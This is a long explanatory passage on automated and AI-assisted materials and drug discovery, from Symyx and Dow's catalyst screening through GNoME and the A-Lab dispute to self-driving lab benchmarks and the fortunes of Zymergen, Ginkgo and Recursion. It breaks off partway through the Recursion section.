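Schultz and the entrepreneur Alejandro Zaffaroni, who had worked together on Affymax, founded Symyx in California in 1994 to sell the approach to industry. The research had started with an $80,000 grant from the Berkeley laboratory, according to AUTM, an association for technology licensing. *Symyx Technologies, Inc*, a company history, puts the start-up capital at $1 million. In 1997 the German chemical maker Hoechst signed a five-year research deal worth $43 million, and in 1999 Symyx raised nearly $80 million by selling shares to the public. Its largest contracts were with ExxonMobil, worth about $200 million over five years from 2003, and Dow Chemical, worth about $120 million over five years from 2005.

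Symyx's *Form 10-K* for 2008, its annual report to investors, says that a chemist and a technician could do 500 to 1,000 experiments a year by traditional methods and 10 to 25 times as many in Symyx's laboratories, at 90% lower cost per experiment. That comes to 5,000 to 25,000 experiments a year. The gain was far below Berkeley's 10,000-fold figure, probably because that figure counted how many samples fit on a chip, while Symyx had to make and test useful quantities of plastics and catalysts.

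By 2005 three of Symyx's materials had reached the market: a catalyst used by Dow, a phosphor (a light-emitting material) used by the imaging company Agfa, and a polymer for electronics used by the Japanese firm JSR. Dow used catalysts from its collaboration with Symyx to make its VERSIFY plastics, which launched in early 2004, according to Adhesives & Sealants Industry's *Dow and Symyx Technologies Commence Alliance Agreement*. By then the two companies had been working together for about five years.

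The research business shrank as the big contracts ran out. Combined revenue from ExxonMobil and Dow fell from $80.6 million in 2006 to $39.3 million in 2009. Symyx's *Form 10-K* for 2009 describes a plan to transfer the laboratory business to a new company led by the unit's president. Symyx would supply about $8.6 million in working capital and receive a $10 million note and about 19.5% of the new company's shares. Symyx expected "no further materials development" of its own. The transfer closed in March 2010, and Symyx (2010) announced that it was now purely a software company. Later that year it merged with another software firm, Accelrys. Xconomy's *After Assimilating Symyx, San Diego’s Accelrys Sets Ambitious Course for Scientific Software* valued the deal at about $175 million. AUTM had put the value of Symyx's shares at about $750 million in 2007.

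In *What ever happened to combinatorial materials discovery?* (Advanced Science News, 2020), the Toronto chemist Geoffrey Ozin wrote that it was unclear whether the work of the 1990s had led to new products, and that the field seemed to fade after about a decade. The three materials show that it did lead to some, but three is few for a company with more than $600 million in customer agreements, even though many of those agreements still had years to run in 2005.

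The end of Symyx's laboratory business is weaker evidence against the method than it looks. Symyx also sold its instruments to customers and named customers' in-house laboratories as its main competitor in research services. A chemical company that had learned to run parallel experiments had less reason to pay Symyx to run them.

### Dow's search for a catalyst

Dow used its own parallel experiments to develop INFUSE, a family of flexible, heat-resistant plastics. Their molecules are long chains of alternating hard and soft segments. Chemists could already make such chains from simple ingredients like ethylene, but only in small batches and at great expense, because each catalyst molecule produced only one chain.

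Dow's *Nomination for the 2012 Presidential Green Chemistry Challenge Award* (2011) describes an alternative in which one catalyst would build hard segments, another would build soft ones, and a shuttling agent would carry growing chains between them. The difficulty was finding three substances that worked together. Dow's chemists tested catalysts with many possible shuttling agents in small robotic reactors, completing more than 1,600 reactions in three weeks. They estimated that conventional methods would have taken several months.

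The chemists looked for combinations that made the chains shorter and more uniform, since a good shuttling agent should do both. They then tested the two best catalysts together in one reactor. They measured uniformity by a ratio that equals 1 when all the chains have the same length. Without a shuttling agent, the ratio was 13.6, because each catalyst made its own kind of chain. With the agent diethylzinc, it fell to 1.33, which showed that chains were moving rapidly between the catalysts.

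Dow says that INFUSE went from concept to commercial launch in less than two years. By 2011 it had over 85 customers, and Dow still offers it for shoe midsoles, elastic films and other uses (*INFUSE™ Olefin Block Copolymers*). An award nomination is bound to be flattering, but the work was also praised outside Dow. *Polyolefin Shuffle* (Ritter, 2006) quotes Geoffrey Coates, a chemist at Cornell University, who called it highly creative and credited a clever screening technique with identifying the catalysts.

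This project was unusually suitable for parallel experiments because the chemists had a definite idea of the mechanism, and chain length was a direct sign of whether it worked. Dow could also make the new plastic in an existing plant. A material that needed a new factory, or approval for use in aircraft, would have taken much longer to sell even if the screen had gone just as well.

### What a chip leaves out

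In their review *Combinatorial materials synthesis*, the Caltech researchers Gregoire, Zhou and Haber, who use these methods, argue that parallel experiments have sped up much materials research but that hopes for an immediate revolution were misguided. One reason is the number of possible materials. Ozin calculates that 50 elements can form about 230,000 groups of four. If a researcher varies the proportions in steps of 10%, with at least 10% of each element, each group allows 84 compositions, for a total of about 19 million. A laboratory that made 10,000 a day would need more than five years to make them all. Trying each at five heating temperatures would extend this to 26 years.

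Faster machines can now cover a space of 19 million compositions. Gregoire and colleagues' group can print mixtures of metals onto glass plates with an inkjet printer and heat up to 200 plates a day, each with about 2,000 samples. At 400,000 samples a day, covering the whole space would take 48 days. But the method works mainly for metal oxides and gives poor control over which crystal structures form. Most laboratories rely on a single method of making samples, and the best material for a given purpose may be one that their method can't produce.

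A material is usually only one part of a device. The performance of a solar cell or a battery depends heavily on the boundaries between materials, and there are far more possible pairs of materials than single materials. Gregoire and colleagues consider lightweight structural materials and room-temperature superconductors exceptions, because what matters for them is the property of the material itself.

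Even a reliably measured result may not hold for material made by factory methods. In one search for better insulators for memory chips, researchers covered more than 30 chemical systems and found that a mixture of zirconium, tin and titanium oxides stored about 25 microcoulombs of charge per square centimetre, compared with 3 to 5 for silicon dioxide. The team could make a film and map its properties at about 4,000 points in under a day, and ordinary single-composition films gave the same results. But chip makers preferred to deposit such layers from a chemical vapor, and when the researchers reviewed the work in 2002, nobody had shown that films made that way were equally good.

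Durability is harder still, because running tests side by side doesn't make any one of them shorter. Engineers therefore speed up aging with heat. Suppose a part must last ten years and the reaction that degrades it doubles in speed with every 10°C rise. At 50°C above normal, it runs 2⁵, or 32, times as fast, so a test of under four months represents ten years. If the rate actually doubles only every 15°C, the same test represents about three years. Testing a thousand samples at once would give a more precise result but wouldn't correct an error in the assumed rate.

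Materials developers therefore often face a problem of predictive validity too, but later than drug developers do. A company can usually check a material's cost, ease of manufacture and durability without risking a patient's health, and can change the recipe or process in response. But each change may require repeating slow tests on full-size samples.

### The Materials Genome Initiative

In June 2011 President Barack Obama announced the Materials Genome Initiative, a program involving several federal agencies, to shorten this whole process. Its founding plan, from the National Science and Technology Council, set a goal of discovering, developing, manufacturing and deploying advanced materials at least twice as fast, at a fraction of the cost.

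Faster discovery alone couldn't meet the initiative's goal. If a material takes 16 years to reach the market, including four for discovery and optimization, making that part a hundred times as fast would still leave a total of about 12 years. The initiative therefore also tried to predict problems that normally appear late. MIT Technology Review explained that a fatal flaw could emerge at any stage, and better models might help engineers avoid it earlier. Gerbrand Ceder, a materials scientist it interviewed, said the main challenge was that research groups and companies had no way to share their data and software.

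The best-known result is the Materials Project, a free online database of material properties calculated from the laws of physics. HUBzero's *Cyberinfrastructure for the Materials Genome Initiative* reports that the database opened in October 2011 with 15,000 compounds and grew to more than 33,000. By June 2014 the government had invested over $250 million in research and infrastructure under the initiative, according to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *The Materials Genome Initiative* (2014).

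It is unknown whether materials now reach the market twice as fast. A proper test would compare development times for a sample of materials begun before and after 2011, including those that failed, but no such comparison seems to have been published. The baseline was also vague. The 2011 plan said development typically took 10 to 20 years, while the Executive Office of the President's *Progress on Materials Genome Initiative* (2012) said it could take 20 years or more. A material that took 10 years would meet the target against a 20-year baseline but show no improvement against a 10-year one.

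Later documents mostly discuss how to speed up materials development. The five-year strategic plan in Materials Genome Initiative (2021) replaced one from 2014. The American Ceramic Society's *Materials Genome Initiative updates strategic plan* lists its three goals as unifying research infrastructure, making better use of data, and training and connecting the workforce. The society expected more attention to manufacturing. None of the three goals sets a measurable target for development time. An article from the National Academy of Engineering calls the original aim of cutting time and cost by 50% "aspirational." In another review, written more than a decade after the launch, Friedersdorf and Warren still describe the move from laboratory to factory as "typically too slow."

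Individual successes don't settle the question, partly because some came before the initiative. INFUSE was on sale by 2008. The company QuesTek used computer models to design Ferrium S53, a steel for aircraft landing gear that first flew in December 2010, after about a decade of work. The models reduced the number of alloys QuesTek had to make, but certifying a structural steel for aircraft also requires strength measurements from several production batches, which thin-film libraries can't supply.

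### GNoME's predicted crystals

The initiative's databases made it possible to train AI systems that propose new materials. In November 2023 Google DeepMind reported in *Nature* that one such system, GNoME, had found 2.2 million new crystal structures that calculations suggested were stable. About 381,000 of them remained stable when the researchers compared them with one another as well as with known compounds. The researchers counted about 48,000 stable crystals known before GNoME.

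A compound is stable in this sense if it has less energy than any mixture of other compounds with the same overall composition. Suppose elements A and B form two known compounds, A₃B at −0.30 electronvolts per atom and AB₃ at −0.40. An equal mixture of the two contains as much A as B and averages −0.35. A proposed compound AB at −0.38 would be stable, while one at −0.33 would tend to break down into the other two. GNoME's neural network quickly estimated these energies for a very large number of candidates. Researchers then checked the promising ones with slower physics calculations and used the results to train the network further.

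The calculation assumes a perfect crystal at absolute zero. It doesn't show how to make the compound or whether it would be useful. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined the list in 2024 and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Some contained scarce radioactive elements, and others were minor variations on known compounds. They argued that DeepMind had listed proposed compounds rather than materials, because a compound becomes a material only when it has a useful function.

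DeepMind's best evidence was that other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures. This supports the stability predictions, but chemists were able to find those compounds without GNoME. Cheetham and Seshadri could examine only a small part of the list closely, so the rest may still contain useful compounds. They thought the method was promising and wanted experts in making crystals to be more involved.

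Other projects have since tried to do more than predict which materials are stable. The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, tried to make predicted compounds, though chemists disputed how many of its products were new. MatterGen, a Microsoft system published in 2025, generates crystals to match a requested property. Its developers had one crystal made, and its measured resistance to compression was within 20% of the target. At the usual pace of 10 to 20 years from discovery to product, any product based on GNoME's list would arrive between 2033 and 2043.

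## Robot scientists and self-driving labs

A self-driving lab uses the results it already has to choose its next experiment. Suppose such a laboratory has to find the furnace temperature that gives the highest yield of a ceramic. It repeats the following steps:

1. A statistical model uses the results so far to predict the yield at every temperature and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.
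2. An algorithm gives each temperature a score based on both numbers and picks the highest.
3. Software translates the choice into instructions for the machines.
4. Robots weigh and mix the powders, heat them, and measure the product.
5. Software works out the yield from the measurement and adds it to the model's data.

People still decide what to maximize, which variables the algorithm may change and when to stop.

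### How the algorithm chooses

Most self-driving labs use a method called Bayesian optimization. The statistical model is often a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar conditions give similar results. In the furnace example, suppose the model starts by expecting a yield of 50% at every temperature, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. It also assumes that the yields at two temperatures d degrees apart have a correlation of exp(−d²/20,000), which is 0.61 for a gap of 100°C and 0.14 for 200°C. The laboratory has measured a yield of 40% at 600°C and 60% at 800°C. For three untested temperatures, the model then gives:

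| Temperature | Predicted yield | Standard deviation | Score (sum of the two) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700°C | 50% | 12 | 62 |
| 900°C | 57% | 16 | 73 |
| 1,000°C | 52% | 20 | 71 |

The algorithm picks 900°C. If the yield there is 75%, the prediction for 1,000°C rises from 52% to 67% and its standard deviation falls to 15. The score for 1,000°C is then 81, so the laboratory tries that temperature next.

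The designer chooses how much weight to give uncertainty. If the score counted the standard deviation twice, the algorithm would have started with 1,000°C, where the model's prediction was most uncertain. Raising the weight shifts the search from small improvements on what already works toward unfamiliar conditions. Another common rule, expected improvement, calculates how much each experiment would raise the best yield so far, on average, and it also picks 900°C here.

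*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) gives a more general rule:

score = expected usefulness of the result + η × expected information − λ × cost − κ × risk

Here η, λ and κ are weights. The information term raises the score of an experiment that would help decide between competing explanations, even if its result has no direct use. With only one variable, a chemist looking at a graph might choose experiments as well as any of these rules. The rules become more useful with five or ten variables, because nobody can easily picture the results.

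### Adam and Eve

Ross King and his colleagues built the first "robot scientist," Adam, at Aberystwyth University in Wales. In 2009 they reported that it had identified the functions of several yeast genes. Biologists knew that yeast must make certain enzymes, because the reactions those enzymes speed up occur in its cells, but didn't know which genes encoded them.

Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010), in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, explain how the system looked for these genes. Its software found genes for the same enzyme in other organisms, searched the yeast genome for similar sequences, and treated each match as a hypothesis. A logical model of yeast metabolism then predicted which nutrients would affect the growth of a strain that lacked the gene. Robots grew that strain and normal yeast, with and without the nutrients, and tracked growth by how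 cloudy the liquid became. They could start up to 1,000 experiments a day, each typically lasting four days.

The software generated 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes, and the experiments supported 12 of the hypotheses. The team verified three of the 12 by hand and found evidence for six more in the published literature. The published evidence makes the results more credible, but it also means some of the knowledge was already partly in print.

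At least one of Adam's conclusions was probably wrong. A strain without the gene YIL033C grew as expected if the gene coded for the enzyme glutaminase. But the gene codes for part of a protein that regulates other proteins, and deleting it could affect growth in the same way. Adam's model of yeast did not include this kind of regulation, so the software could not propose this explanation, however many experiments the robots ran.

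In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously. Its discoveries added small details to what was known about yeast metabolism. Adam had more influence as a model for later systems, starting with Eve, which King's group built to find drugs for neglected tropical diseases.

The robot scientist Eve can test more than 10,000 compounds a day. It screens a random part of a library, retests the hits, and fits an equation that predicts a compound's activity from its structure (Williams, Bilsland and colleagues, 2015, *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs*). It then picks 64 untested compounds at a time, favoring those with high predicted activity and high uncertainty. Eve can't make new compounds, so it can only choose from those in its library.

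The assay uses living yeast. Malaria parasites, yeast and people all need an enzyme called DHFR. The team replaced the yeast's DHFR gene with the parasite's version in one strain, a drug-resistant parasite's version in another, and the human version in a third. A promising compound slows the growth of the two strains with parasite genes but not the one with the human gene. This rules out many compounds that are simply toxic, which an assay on purified enzyme would not do. Each new assay took one person about a month to build and cost about $15,000.

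With these assays, the team found that TNP-470, an experimental cancer drug, strongly blocks DHFR from one of the malaria parasites. The parasite's enzyme was about 1,000 times as sensitive to it as the human one. The algorithm contributed little to this result, because the team was looking for new uses of existing drugs and ran Eve as an ordinary screening robot on a library of about 1,600 approved drugs. The evidence that choosing compounds by algorithm saves money came from an economic model.

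Eve's best-known result concerns triclosan, an antibacterial ingredient of some soaps and toothpastes. Bilsland, van Vliet and colleagues (2018), in *Plasmodium dihydrofolate reductase is a second enzyme target*, reported that triclosan acts on the malaria parasite's DHFR enzyme. Researchers already knew that triclosan inhibited malaria parasites in a dish and in mice, according to *Current Advances in Detection and Treatment of Babesiosis*, a 2012 review, but they attributed the effect to a different enzyme. Finding this second target could still be useful, since parasites may find it harder to become resistant to a drug with two.

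Triclosan has not become a malaria medicine, and researchers were still studying it in the laboratory in 2026. In *Contact-mediated triclosan delivery for transmission blocking of Plasmodium in Anopheles stephensi*, infected mosquitoes that touched surfaces with the heaviest triclosan coatings later carried over 86% fewer parasites.

### Liverpool's mobile chemist

Adam and Eve were large fixed installations. Andrew Cooper's group at the University of Liverpool instead built a robot that could work in a laboratory designed for people. The robot, an arm on a wheeled base, carries samples between ordinary instruments. *Embodied Science Agents* (2026), a paper on automated experiments, lists it among the landmarks of the field.

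In 2020 the group reported that the robot had run 688 experiments in eight days to find a better mixture for making hydrogen from water with light. A Bayesian algorithm chose the amounts of ten ingredients. Even with only three possible amounts of each, testing every combination would take 59,049 experiments, or nearly two years at the same pace. The best mixtures were about six times as active as the starting ones. They also used up one of their ingredients while producing hydrogen, so they were of interest to catalyst researchers but not a practical source of fuel.

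### The dispute over the A-Lab

The A-Lab, directed by Gerbrand Ceder in Berkeley, works with solid powders, which are harder for robots to handle than liquids. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, November 2023) reported its first results. The team gave the lab a list of compounds that calculations predicted to be stable or nearly so. For each target, software trained on published recipes generated up to five recipes. Robots mixed the ingredients, heated them in a furnace and ground up the product. They then measured how the powder scattered X-rays, which produces a pattern of peaks characteristic of the crystals in it.

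If the target made up less than half the product, another algorithm proposed a new recipe based on the reactions seen so far. For example, one route to a calcium iron phosphate first formed two very stable compounds, which left only 8 thousandths of an electronvolt of energy per atom to drive the last step. The algorithm found a route through a different compound, which left 77 thousandths and raised the yield by about 70%.

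The paper originally reported "41 novel compounds" from 58 targets in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon questioned the claim online, then worked with Leslie Schoop of Princeton University on a full analysis. Their paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

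The most common problem was disorder. The calculations assumed that each element occupies its own fixed positions in the crystal, but in many real compounds two metals share the same positions at random. One target, Mg₃NiO₄, was supposed to have magnesium and nickel atoms in a regular arrangement. That arrangement would produce an X-ray peak near 21 degrees, but the peak was missing.

The spacing of the atoms also suggested a random mixture. The repeating unit is 4.214 ångströms wide in magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide (an ångström is a tenth of a nanometre). In a random mixture, the width changes roughly in proportion to the share of nickel. The A-Lab's product measured 4.203, which implies that about a quarter of the metal atoms were nickel, as in the recipe. The robots had apparently made an ordinary mixed oxide that chemists had studied for years.

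Leeman and colleagues checked 36 syntheses that the A-Lab team had classed as full successes, including two that needed human help. They found at least one of the following problems in 35 of them:

| Problem | Syntheses affected |
|---|---|
| No evidence for the predicted arrangement of atoms, and a disordered version was already known | 24 |
| The proposed structure fitted the X-ray pattern very poorly | 18 |
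| The team had fitted a different structure from the one it predicted | 8 |
| The compound was correctly identified but already reported | 3 |

Five of the products were related to Naples yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used. But Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the X-ray data from published graphs, and they acknowledged that their interpretations were not definitive.

According to Chemistry World (2024), Ceder replied in December 2023 that a person could certainly analyze the samples better, but that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. Susan Latturner, a chemist at Florida State University who was not involved, told the magazine that the approach was interesting and worth publishing. She thought it suited molecules better than inorganic solids, because changing a molecule's composition alters its crystals in an obvious way.

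*Nature* published a correction in January 2026. In Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues' *Author Correction*, the team explained that it had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science." The team had also re-analyzed the X-ray patterns by hand, and outside reviewers had checked the work. It removed one compound that had been in the software's training data, leaving 40 reported successes among 57 targets. It upheld 36 of the 40 and judged the other four inconclusive. (These 36 are not the same set as the 36 that Leeman and colleagues examined.)

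The critics therefore won the argument about novelty. They also showed that the lab's software could not be trusted to identify the products without human supervision. The A-Lab team still has good evidence that the robots succeeded in 63% of cases, but the corrected paper counts making a partly disordered version of a target as a success, and some of the samples contained prominent by-products. If most of the targets were disordered compounds that chemists already knew how to make, the 63% success rate is weak evidence of how often the lab could make something new.

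According to the corrected paper, the lab tried 353 recipes, and 30% produced their targets. Recipes based on the published literature produced 30 of the 36 successful compounds, and the feedback loop, an algorithm that learned from failed experiments, added the other six.

### How many experiments the algorithms save

Researchers measure the benefit of an algorithm by comparing it with a reference method, such as choosing experiments at random. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, define two measures. The acceleration factor compares the number of experiments needed to reach a given result:

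acceleration factor = (experiments the reference method needs) ÷ (experiments the self-driving lab needs)

The enhancement factor compares the best results after the same number of experiments:

enhancement factor = (self-driving lab's best result) ÷ (reference method's best result)

Suppose a random search reaches a yield of 80% after 60 experiments and an algorithm reaches it after 10. The acceleration factor is 60 ÷ 10, or 6. If the random search reached 50% after 10 experiments, the enhancement factor at that point is 80 ÷ 50, or 1.6.

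If a fraction F of all possible conditions give a result below some level, the chance that n random experiments all fall below it is Fⁿ. A laboratory searching at random therefore needs 69 experiments for an even chance of a result in the top 1%, since 0.99⁶⁹ is about one half. With an acceleration factor of 6, meaning one-sixth as many experiments, it would need about 12.

Adesiji and colleagues found 42 studies of self-driving labs that reported 63 benchmarks. The median acceleration factor was 6, with a range of 1.3 to 100, and it tended to be larger when there were more variables.

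The review lists 33 acceleration factors individually, and 19 of them compare an algorithm with random search. Only seven of the 33 come from physical experiments. Another 19 come from algorithms searching tables of results that laboratories had already collected, and the remaining seven come from computer models. The largest factor, 100, came from a simulated search based on experimental data for metal films, in which an algorithm did as well in 100 steps as random sampling did in 10,000.

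Searching a table is cheap and repeatable, but it leaves out equipment failures and much of the noise of new measurements. The physical comparisons are more realistic, and their median is higher, at 18, but there are only seven, too few to rely on. Two come from the same study, and a third compares two versions of Bayesian optimization. Good results may also have been more likely to be published, since only about 40% of the 111 papers the review found reported a benchmark.

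The measured benefit of an algorithm can depend greatly on the metric. In one physical experiment, researchers at Boston University looked for a tough plastic structure that a 3D printer could make. Testing 600 designs three times each took 1,800 tests, and their algorithm found a better design with about a hundred. That is an acceleration factor of 18, or 56 with a different performance level as the goal. The enhancement factor was only 1.2, meaning that the designs the algorithm found were not much tougher.

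The enhancement factor can't exceed the best possible result divided by the median one. If the best alloy in a set is 30% stronger than the median alloy, no algorithm can achieve a factor above 1.3. Adesiji and colleagues also found that the advantage usually peaks after 10 to 20 experiments per variable and then shrinks, since a random search eventually finds good conditions too.

### Comparisons with people

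Random search is a convenient reference, but scientists don't work that way. Adesiji and colleagues describe only a few comparisons with human experimenters. In the largest, 50 expert chemists and a Bayesian algorithm competed to find the values of ten variables that gave the highest yield in one reaction, using results that a laboratory had already measured. The chemists' yields were 15% higher than the algorithm's over the first five experiments, presumably because they knew which conditions usually work. By the 15th experiment the algorithm had overtaken them on average, and within 50 it had found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did.

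Another comparison used a computer model in which only the synthesis temperature varied. Human experts needed 13 or 14 trials to find the best temperature and the algorithm needed 10, an acceleration factor of 1.3. In a third comparison, using battery electrolyte data, even random search was 1.3 times as efficient as the human strategy, and an algorithm was six times as efficient as random search.

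These comparisons suggest that algorithms search better than people once there are many variables and enough experiments to learn from. The chemists' early lead matters when experiments are so expensive that a laboratory can afford only a few. All three comparisons also fixed the options in advance, whereas a chemist in a real laboratory can give up on a reaction that looks hopeless and try another.

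### Faster experiments or fewer experiments

The acceleration factor compares numbers of experiments, not hours. If robots run experiments ten times as fast as a person and an algorithm cuts the number needed to a sixth, the search finishes 60 times as fast. Most of that gain comes from the robots' speed, which earlier automated laboratories also had.

*The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* (Scientific American, June 2026) reports that the A-Lab now runs experiments at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher. The article doesn't explain how this was measured. In 2023 the lab tested 353 recipes in 17 days, or about 21 a day. If that was 100 times human speed, a person would complete one recipe about every five days. That might be right for a chemist who weighs, heats, grinds and measures one sample at a time, but not for one who heats a dozen samples together. The lab may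 also have become faster since 2023.

The figure of 100 describes the pace of work and is not comparable with the median acceleration factor of 6. Nobody has reported how many recipes a skilled chemist would have needed for the A-Lab's 57 targets. The figure also leaves out the time needed to check the results. The robots made the disputed compounds in 17 days, but the team did not publish the correction that settled how many it could claim until more than two years after the original paper.

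Some experiments can't be sped up much. Adam's robots could start 1,000 experiments a day, but each ran for about four days, so ten rounds, each based on the results of the one before, would have taken at least 40 days.

### What still stops the machines

Many interruptions are mundane. According to Scientific American, the A-Lab halts when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out. The software alerts a graduate student, who may log in from bed, look through the lab's cameras and try to fix the problem. When a computer could not start commercial equipment directly, the team attached a fake finger to press the button.

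An automated lab can also fail because it lacks a simple technique. Slow reactions were involved in 11 of the 17 targets that the A-Lab failed to make. Chemists usually deal with these by grinding the product again and heating it for longer or at a higher temperature, but the lab's algorithm did not have these options. When the researchers did this by hand, they reported making two more of the targets, although one was the disputed Mg₃NiO₄. In other cases an ingredient evaporated, the product melted into a glass, or the compound was not stable as originally calculated. A better search algorithm would not have solved any of these problems.

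Ambiguous measurements are more serious in a self-driving lab because it keeps running after misreading one. An X-ray pattern may fit two different structures almost equally well, particularly when the two metals involved scatter X-rays similarly. If the software picks the wrong structure, it records a success, stops looking for a better recipe and moves on. Leeman and colleagues recommend testing whether known compounds could explain a pattern before concluding that a sample contains something new. They also recommend checking the sample's composition with other methods.

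Random noise also raises the number of experiments needed. In Adesiji and colleagues' simulations, the increase was sharpest when good results occupied a narrow peak, where a small change in conditions made a large difference. Many valuable discoveries may lie on such peaks. Milad Abolhasani of North Carolina State University, who builds self-driving labs, has also pointed to problems with the precision and robustness of some systems. NC State's *Do AI-driven Chemistry Labs Actually Work?* lists seven figures that he and Amanda Volk want every laboratory to report, including how long it can run without help and how reproducible its results are.

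Living cells add further difficulties, such as contamination. *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, a 2025 review, describes a system that avoided contamination while testing 143 ways of growing cells for the retina. The review also describes an algorithm that optimized an enzyme assay after testing only 7% of the possible combinations, though a random search would usually find a good combination early too.

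### Discoveries in use

No drug or material discovered by a self-driving lab appears to have entered general use by late 2026. The most informative account of progress is the *Impact Report* (2026) of the Acceleration Consortium, which coordinates about 50 such labs at the University of Toronto. The consortium describes itself as "still in the build phase." Its results include catalysts for producing hydrogen, tiny fat particles for delivering drugs, and software that helps personal care companies develop formulas. It also reports that a spinout discovers cooling fluids for data centers about 100 times as fast as conventional methods, but gives no details of the comparison.

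Other recent results are also at the laboratory stage. NC State's *Self-Driving Chemistry Lab Discovers Catalysts That Can Switch Products on Demand* (June 2026) describes a system that searches hundreds of catalyst recipes and reaction conditions for better ways to make industrial chemicals.

It is too early to count this as a failure. Adesiji and colleagues date the first self-driving lab for materials research to less than a decade ago, too recently for most new materials to have reached the market. Improved formulas for existing products, such as the emulsions that the Toronto program studies with Unilever, could arrive much sooner because a company can often make them in the same factory. Some may already be on sale without the public knowing how they were developed, since companies have little reason to announce which experiments led to a new product.

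## Companies that combined laboratory automation with machine learning

Several companies invested in laboratory robots and machine learning before self-driving labs had produced much evidence that the combination worked. They expected data from each project to make the next one cheaper, so that an expensive laboratory would eventually pay for itself. Ginkgo Bioworks, founded in 2008, and Zymergen and Recursion, both founded in 2013, together raised billions of dollars on versions of this plan.

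### Zymergen

Zymergen, a California company, engineered microbes to make ingredients for new materials. Robots built and tested altered strains, and machine learning helped choose which genetic changes to try. The company aimed to launch products in about half the time and at a tenth of the cost of traditional chemical companies. Biofuels Digest's *Zy Spy an IPO* quotes the comparison in its prospectus: DuPont spent over 10 years and about $500 million developing Kevlar. The trade magazine GEN gives Zymergen's estimates for a typical product:

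| Step | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Design the molecule and the material | 1–2 years | $5 million |
| Engineer a microbe to make it | About 1 year | $5 million |
| Scale up production | 3 years | $40 million |

Even on these figures, most of the money went to scaling up. Robots could help with part of this step, because it included improving the microbe's output. But even if the first two steps had been free and instantaneous, a product would still have needed $40 million and three years.

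By late 2020 Zymergen had raised over $800 million and had one product on the market, a film called Hyaline for the touch sensors in flexible screens. For the first version, Zymergen bought the key ingredient from a chemical supplier while it worked on producing one by microbial fermentation. The company had planned to wait for substantial sales of Hyaline before listing its shares, but it was short of cash and markets were favorable, so it went public in April 2021 at a valuation of around $3 billion, according to ICIS's *Zymergen aims to accelerate biopolymers development and scale-up* (2021).

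The US Securities and Exchange Commission (2024) later found that Zymergen had misled investors in the $530 million offering. The prospectus put the display market for Hyaline at over $1 billion, but more than 99% of that came from two uses for which customers had already found the film too expensive, unnecessary or both. The finance team had assumed a price of $100 per square metre in those markets, where the dominant films sold for about $20. The sales team estimated the whole market at $42 million to $100 million. Zymergen also gave analysts revenue forecasts that it called conservative, after the finance team had asked the sales team to raise them.

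In August 2021 Zymergen announced that it expected no product revenue that year and very little the next, and its shares fell about 76%. The company dropped Hyaline in November, agreed in July 2022 to a sale that valued it at about $300 million, and filed for bankruptcy in October 2023. It settled the SEC's case for $30 million without admitting or denying the findings. An SEC official, quoted by Cooley PubCo (2024), called the company's statements to investors "unsupported hype."

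The SEC's findings concern what Zymergen told investors, not how well its robots worked. Several large customers dropped out or delayed because of technical problems that appeared when they tested the film. Others had no use for it at the price, and better strain engineering would have changed that only by making the film much cheaper. One failed product isn't enough to estimate what a typical one would have cost. But Zymergen raised more than $1.3 billion in all, over 26 times its estimate of the cost of one product, and never earned significant revenue from any.

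### Ginkgo Bioworks

Ginkgo, which bought Zymergen, had avoided the risk of choosing products itself by engineering microbes and other cells for customers. Its founders, most of them from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built an automated laboratory called the foundry to do this work. Customers paid fees and often promised royalties or shares. Ginkgo said the foundry's output had roughly tripled every year since 2015 while the cost of each operation halved. In September 2021 the company went public at a valuation of about $15 billion.

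The number of projects grew quickly after that, but revenue from them did not:

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cell engineering programs | 31 | 59 | 78 |
| Revenue from cell engineering | $113 million | $144 million | $144 million |

New programs rose 2.5-fold and revenue by about a quarter, though the two don't correspond exactly because programs last several years. Some customers were start-ups that Ginkgo had helped to create, so their fees were weaker evidence of demand than fees from independent companies. Ginkgo's COVID-19 testing business raised total revenue for a while but shrank as the pandemic receded. The company lost about $890 million in 2023, including write-downs and pay in shares.

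A foundry has high fixed costs, so its average cost per program depends heavily on how many programs it runs. Suppose the building, robots and staff cost $300 million a year and each program needs another $500,000 of materials. With 100 programs, the average cost is $3.5 million. With 300, it is $1.5 million. Faster robots let the foundry run more programs, but the average cost hardly changes unless more customers arrive. Royalties were supposed to make up the difference, but they depended on customers' products reaching the market, which takes years and often fails.

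Ginkgo cut more than a third of its staff in 2024, and by the end of the year its market value was well below $1 billion. It turned to selling data to companies that train AI models and to selling its automation. Its main system consists of carts, each holding one instrument and a robotic arm, that laboratories can rearrange as their work changes. The design came from Zymergen. Cowen's *Sale to Ginkgo Bioworks Holdings, Inc* had listed Zymergen's "modular laboratory automation offering" among the company's attractions. Ginkgo has also lent its laboratory to OpenAI for an experiment in which an AI model chose the tests. Symyx, the materials company, also sold instruments to customers who then had less need for its research services.

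### Recursion's map of biology

Recursion, based in Salt Lake City, automated phenotypic screening. Its robots run the following steps:

1. Grow human cells in plates with 1,536 wells. In each well, switch off one gene or add one compound.
2. Stain several parts of the cell with fluorescent dyes and photograph every well.
3. Use a neural network to turn each image into a long list of numbers that describes how the cells look.
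4. Average repeated wells and subtract the values for untreated cells, which leaves a vector showing how the treatment changed the cells.

The software then compares treatments by the angle between their vectors:

similarity of a and b = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

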